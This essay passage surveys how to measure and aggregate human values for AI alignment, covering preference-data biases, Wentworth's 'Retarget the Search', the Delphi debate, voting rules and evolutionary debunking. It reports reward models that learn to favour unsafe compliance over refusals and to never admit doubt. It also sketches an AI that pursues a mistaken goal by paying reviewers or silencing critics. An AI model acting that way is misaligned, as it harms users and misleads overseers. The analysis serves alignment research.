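| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | -14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | -34 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |

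The strongest of these safety problems is in LMArena, where users tended to vote against answers that correctly refused toxic requests, often in favor of unsafe ones. Many developers mix LMArena votes with HH-RLHF ratings, which trains a model both to refuse such requests and to comply with them.

The preference in HH-RLHF against expressing uncertainty is subtler. People who want a helpful answer reasonably dislike evasion, but a model trained on their preferences may learn never to admit doubt.

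The -34 for sustainability could mislead readers into thinking that the raters don't care about the environment, though 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. The votes are sensible, but a model trained on them might avoid the subject even when someone asks about it.

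A small correction to the votes can help a lot. A scoring model trained on LMArena picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the researchers swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the result rose to 46.2% with no clear loss on other abilities, though the model still failed more than half the tests.

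The features are probably meaningful. Some raters had explained their choices, and 60.4% of their explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair they compared, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. But the features captured only about two-thirds of what a full scoring model could predict about people's choices, so a developer who relies on the list will miss some preferences. The features also correlate with votes but may not cause them.

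The votes alone can't show which preferences are unwanted. An LMArena user who asks for something dangerous and votes for the answer that provides it may be expressing a real preference, but the answer could hurt other people who have no vote. Movva and colleagues had to rely on their own judgement that the refusals were right.

A measurement of people's values could supply some of that missing evidence. The developer would score the same pairs with a probe whose results match surveys well, then send human reviewers the pairs where the probe's scores conflict with the votes. The reviewers would still have to decide which is wrong. BERT's direction would be wrong about eating meat, while the voters would probably be wrong about toxic requests. The comparison would also miss errors that the probe and the voters share. If people reward flattery in their votes and praise it in their writing,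 a probe trained on that writing may score it highly too.

A fault in the feedback matters only if the model learns it. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) took a model already tuned on human feedback and trained probes on its activations to estimate what feedback it had learned to predict. They then compared these estimates with the real feedback. With both methods, a developer could find out whether the model had learned the voters' dislike of refusals, or had picked up something that the voters never rewarded.

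### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) suggests a far more ambitious use for what researchers find inside a model. Instead of rewarding an AI for good behaviour and hoping that it adopts the right goal, developers would set the goal directly. The proposal, which Wentworth calls "Just Retarget the Search", has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for the alignment target, such as human values or what the user intends.
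2. Find the part of the AI that searches for ways to achieve goals.
3. Set that search to pursue the concept.

The idea depends on the AI having a general ability to plan that works for many different goals. People seem to have one. Wentworth mentions a colleague who worked out how to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and, on another occasion, how to get books shipped abroad by Christmas. If an AI has a similar ability and developers can find where it is located in the model, they could give the AI a new goal without retraining it.

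The other assumption, that the AI has a suitable concept for developers to find, is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth expects that developers would have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts, and that "user intention" would be easier to express in those terms than "human values".

If both assumptions hold, the proposal removes a central problem of alignment, that training may give an AI a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The developers would still have to choose the right target.

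A concept located inside an AI has to meet a much higher standard to serve as a goal than to serve as a measurement. A social scientist can learn a lot from a direction that correlates with surveys at 0.8, but a powerful search for the highest-scoring plan would favor large errors like the one in the restaurant example. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that an AI may have a concept that corresponds to what we care about but is too fuzzy to use as a goal.

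Developers also have to identify the right concept. Suppose they find a feature that predicts, perhaps very accurately, whether a writer will approve of an event, and mistake it for the AI's concept of what is good for people. A search aimed at that feature would look for plans that lead people to write approvingly. Those plans could include treating people well, but also paying reviewers or frightening critics into silence.

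Finally, the concept has to keep its meaning while the AI learns. An AI that comes to understand the world in new terms may no longer have anything that matches the old concept, just as modern chemistry has nothing that matches phlogiston, the substance people once thought burning things released. Wentworth recognises this danger and does not consider the proposal robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

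In the discussion of the post, some readers doubted that advanced AIs will have a search that developers can retarget. A chess program such as Stockfish finds good moves quickly because it has shortcuts for judging who is winning. Most of these shortcuts would be useless for a different goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps in a maze wherever the exit is. That seems plausible for mazes but less so for values, where even estimating a plan's long-run effect on people's lives may take skills that the AI never had a reason to learn.

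One commenter also objected that the proposal would be useless without excellent tools. Other safety methods can benefit from weak ones. In a debate between two AIs, for instance, one might be able to show a human judge only that the other's activations are related to making pathogens. The judge could act on that, but it wouldn't help anyone write down a complete goal.

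## Can a measure of what people value say what to aim for?

Suppose researchers had a perfect measure of what people value. For any action and any group, it would give the exact share who approve and how strongly they feel, and it would separate what they value from what they think others approve of. To turn it into a goal for an AI, developers would still have to decide whose approval counts and whether approval is a good enough reason to do something.

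### From approval to obligation

In 1850, a perfect measurement of opinion among white people in the American South would have shown wide approval of slavery. Counting everyone equally might not have changed the result, because enslaved people were a minority in most Southern states. An AI that followed the measurement would have helped catch people escaping slavery, and more accurate data would not have prevented this.

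The reasoning behind such an AI has two steps:

1. Most people approve of returning runaway slaves.
2. Therefore, an AI should help to return them.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, such as "an AI should do what most people approve of". Asking people whether they accept that premise would only produce another fact about what people approve of. Gabriel uses this distinction between facts and values to argue that an AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people may be mistaken. Training on examples of good conduct doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody has to choose the examples and decide, for instance, whether to leave out the behaviour of sociopaths.

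Some philosophers think there are no moral truths for people to be mistaken about. But a developer who agrees still has to choose whether to aim for the moral beliefs of 1850 or those of today.

### Delphi and its critics

The best-known dispute about learning ethics from people's judgements concerns Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training a language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Its accuracy on new examples from the same collection, measured as agreement with people's judgements, was 92.8%.

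Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole project, not to the remaining 7%. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, meaning it reports what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that answers "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its makers intend.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the truth. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions, unlike the weight of an ox, have no single answer that anyone can check.

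Averaging can fail even if moral questions do have correct answers. Suppose each guess is the truth plus an error *b* that everyone shares, plus an individual error with variance *s*. The expected squared error of the average of *n* guesses is then

*b*² + *s*/*n*

If people overestimate a weight by 100 pounds on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 200 pounds, the average of 10,000 guesses will still be about 100 pounds too high. A scale would reveal the mistake, but there is no similar instrument for checking moral judgments. Talat and colleagues point out that prejudice against Roma people is the majority view in some parts of Europe. Asking more people there would only measure the prejudice more precisely.

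Their last objection is that moral views improve through argument, and a model that outputs the average judgement gives people nobody to argue with. Attitudes to slavery and homosexuality, for example, changed because people disagreed with accepted opinion. It is also unclear who is responsible for Delphi's answers, because the crowd workers who supplied the judgements don't control how it recombines them.

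In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which records moral opinions without endorsing them. They say nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority. They also deny that contradictory judgements make a bad starting point. In what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people begin with conflicting judgements, then adjust both their judgements and their principles until the two agree.

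The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey gives the share of a named population that holds a view, whereas Delphi outputs only a verdict such as "it's wrong". Researchers who read values from a model can avoid this criticism by reporting whose views a score represents and how much those people disagree. But Jiang and colleagues also want systems like Delphi to make other AI systems aware of human values, and researchers have already used Delphi to guide agents in text-based games. In these uses, the score helps determine what a machine does, so Talat and colleagues' objection applies.

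The reply about contradictory judgements is stronger, but somebody has to work towards reflective equilibrium after collecting the judgements, and Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't do this the way the theory requires. They also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard that didn't come from averaging everyone's views, and they note that using it excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

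### Preferences and roles

A perfect measurement of what people value would help most if the alignment target were people's actual preferences, because it would supply nearly everything needed except a rule for combining them. But Gabriel gives several reasons to reject this target. People want things that harm them, and some want to harm others. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want very little. The measurement would correctly record that this person is content, and an AI that satisfied measured preferences would leave their circumstances unchanged.

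*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are evidence about people's values and shouldn't be the target themselves. One reason is that people sometimes have no preference to measure. The paper imagines someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two, which is different from being indifferent, since an extra £100 would settle the choice for someone who was indifferent. A projection can't represent this inability to rank, because it gives each country a number and one number is nearly always higher.

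Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should respect the user's values, refuse to harm others, and help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better. They point out that human feedback often already works this way, since raters judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

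Measurements would be useful for this target once people had agreed on the standards. An assistant meant to be tactful needs to know what offends people in Jakarta and in Glasgow, which is a factual question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may have learned roughly what such concepts mean, and suggest using this knowledge as one part of a more structured model of how people decide. In that model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then chooses. Separate directions for different moral concerns could help with the evaluation, but they wouldn't supply the weights.

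What people generally approve of also doesn't determine what a particular role requires. For example, most people approve of loyalty to friends, but a system that marks exams shouldn't show that loyalty.

### Values that people come to see as wiser

Another possible target is the values people endorse on reflection. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect these from 500 Americans. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked participants how ChatGPT should answer one of three difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It then asked what they pay attention to when they make similar choices, and turned their answers into short descriptions called values cards. The cards are much more specific than single words like "honesty", which could mean qualifying claims to fit the evidence, choosing words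 that others won't misunderstand, or saying what feels true even when it is hard. A single honesty direction in a model might merge these three meanings.

Participants next read stories about people who moved from one value to another, and said whether those people had become wiser. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph", with 85 values and 100 links from a less wise value to a wiser one. They ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks high if people judge it wiser than other high-ranking values. One value, "Informed Autonomy", came from a woman who had considered an abortion and so had experience relevant to this question. It ranked at the top under PageRank but slightly lower in a count of direct votes.

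Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging values as vectors. They argue that an average loses the context in which each value applies and selects "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They also consider telling a model to be wise and relying on whatever it has learned about wisdom. They say this could work, but nobody would know what the model's values were, or whether they were the best available rather than average or biased. Reading the model's activations might help identify its values, but knowing what a model treats as wise doesn't show that the model is right about wisdom.

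In the trial, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, which is impressive for a process that dealt with abortion. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may have come from persuasive stories. The researchers acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. Even a perfect moral graph would only record which values people consider wiser, so developers would still need a reason to treat those judgements as authoritative.

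### Principles that people who disagree could accept

Gabriel thinks developers should look for principles that people with different moral views could each accept for their own reasons. Human rights are a candidate, since people support them on religious, philosophical and practical grounds. Gabriel doesn't think developers should look for the one true morality, because even if they found it, they couldn't persuade everybody else.

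To look for such principles, researchers could measure each group separately and see what all of them approve of. But groups can approve of the same word and mean different things by it, so finding that every group approves of "fairness" would not show that they agree on what is fair. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found growing agreement on principles such as fairness, but large differences in how the documents interpreted them. For some people, fairness only requires an unbiased procedure, while for others it also depends on who gains and who loses.

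Gabriel also considers what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Measurements of current approval are nearly irrelevant to this test, because it is meant to stop people from favouring the views they already hold. Facts about how badly an AI could treat the worst-off would matter much more.

Working out what everybody would agree to takes a lot of time and computing power. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the answer when either is short. The paper assumes that an ideal agreement maximises mutual benefit, which it defines by people's preferences or welfare. Accurate measurements of preferences would therefore be useful for working out what people would agree to, but the case for seeking agreement doesn't come from them.

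### Three groups and three options

Every target that involves more than one person needs a rule for combining their values. Suppose a school's AI tutor learns that a 15-year-old has been drinking, and a perfect measurement gives the following approval scores, from 0 to 10, for 100 people in three groups.

| | Tell the parents | Suggest the school counsellor | Keep it private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (40 people) | 8 | 7 | 2 |
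| Group B (35 people) | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Group C (25 people) | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| **Average score** | 5.65 | **6.40** | 4.10 |
| **Points from rankings** | **150** | 100 | 50 |

If the school averages the scores, the tutor should suggest the counsellor. The last row uses the Borda count, a voting rule in which each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Under that rule, the tutor should tell the parents.

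Both rules are reasonable. The average reflects how strongly Group C objects to telling the parents, perhaps because some of its members grew up with violent parents. But it relies on a 0 meaning the same thing from one person as from another. The Borda count doesn't rely on this, but it doesn't reflect that Groups A and B only slightly prefer telling the parents. More accurate scores wouldn't settle which rule to use. Gabriel also mentions a series of proofs, beginning with those of Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, that any consistent rule for combining individual rankings violates some very mild condition of reasonableness.

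The choice of rule for combining people's preferences already affects AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling many people's feedback in the usual way is equivalent to a Borda count. A developer who compared a probe's average scores with the outputs of a model trained on feedback could therefore find a conflict even if both reflected the same people perfectly.

An average also needs weights. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under certain assumptions about rationality, a group's overall utility for an outcome *x* must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

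*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, and he needed a separate argument to make the weights equal. When the values come from text, the weights depend partly on how much each person writes, which is hard to defend as a principle of justice.

Giving everyone's answers equal weight isn't always right either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. It may still be fairer to give the copyright holders a veto. For judgements about harmful language, the researchers suggest giving more weight to the people it affects most, who may also know more about the harm.

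### Values with an evolutionary explanation

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, raise a doubt that applies even when everybody agrees. They describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection worked like the pill, giving us values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

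Some versions of the argument target particular values, such as selfishness, the desire for retribution, or the priority people give to humans over other animals. Others target all moral beliefs.

If any of these arguments is sound, evolution could be a source of the shared error *b* in the ox example. Neither surveying more people nor using a better probe would reduce this error, because everyone has much the same evolutionary history. Agreement between cultures would also be less reassuring, since it might come from common ancestry.

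The broadest version is little use to developers. Dale and Saad point out that it would also undermine whatever judgement developers used to replace the measured values. The narrower versions are more helpful because they pick out specific values to examine. If a measurement showed that people care much less about foreigners than about their neighbours, developers could ask whether anything besides evolved tribal loyalty supports the difference.

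These arguments are very controversial, and some philosophers reject them because they would also undermine too many other beliefs. The arguments are also weaker if morality depends on our attitudes, as etiquette does. Dale and Saad reply that the arguments could still matter in that case, because people who learned where a value came from might abandon it after reflection.

Dale and Saad also warn against letting an AI act on such arguments too readily. An AI that learned to discount tribal feelings might go on to discount the special concern people have for friends and family. They would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, because people can correct an AI that ignores a good argument, but a bad argument could make a safe AI dangerous. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks that acts only when most or all of its members agree. However, a system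 this cautious that started with the values of 1850 would have been slow to turn against slavery.

### Finding out what to ask

Measurements can still help people choose a target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as information about what people care about, and developers could treat readings from a model the same way.

Suppose a company is designing an AI system for care homes and has a list of goals for falls, medicines and meals. A researcher measures approval in posts by residents and their families, and finds that talking to residents as if they were children scores as badly as serving their dinner cold. The company hadn't thought of this, so it asks the residents. They might confirm that it matters, explain that they don't mind it from one particular nurse, or say that the researcher has misunderstood.

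The measurement doesn't have to be very accurate for this purpose, because a false lead only results in an unnecessary question. It also doesn't have to come from an average, since a concern that only a few people mention may be the most useful discovery. Talat and colleagues' main objections are also much weaker here, because the residents can argue with the finding and the company remains responsible for what it does next.

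Measurements can also test factual claims that people make when they argue about targets. If the managers say that all residents would gladly give up some privacy for safety, a good measurement could show that many wouldn't, though not how much privacy the residents should have.

The company would still have some power over the result, because it decides which findings to put to the residents. It may also be tempted to skip the meetings, which cost more than running a probe. Residents with advanced dementia don't write posts, so someone would have to spend time with them and ask nurses and family members what upsets these residents.
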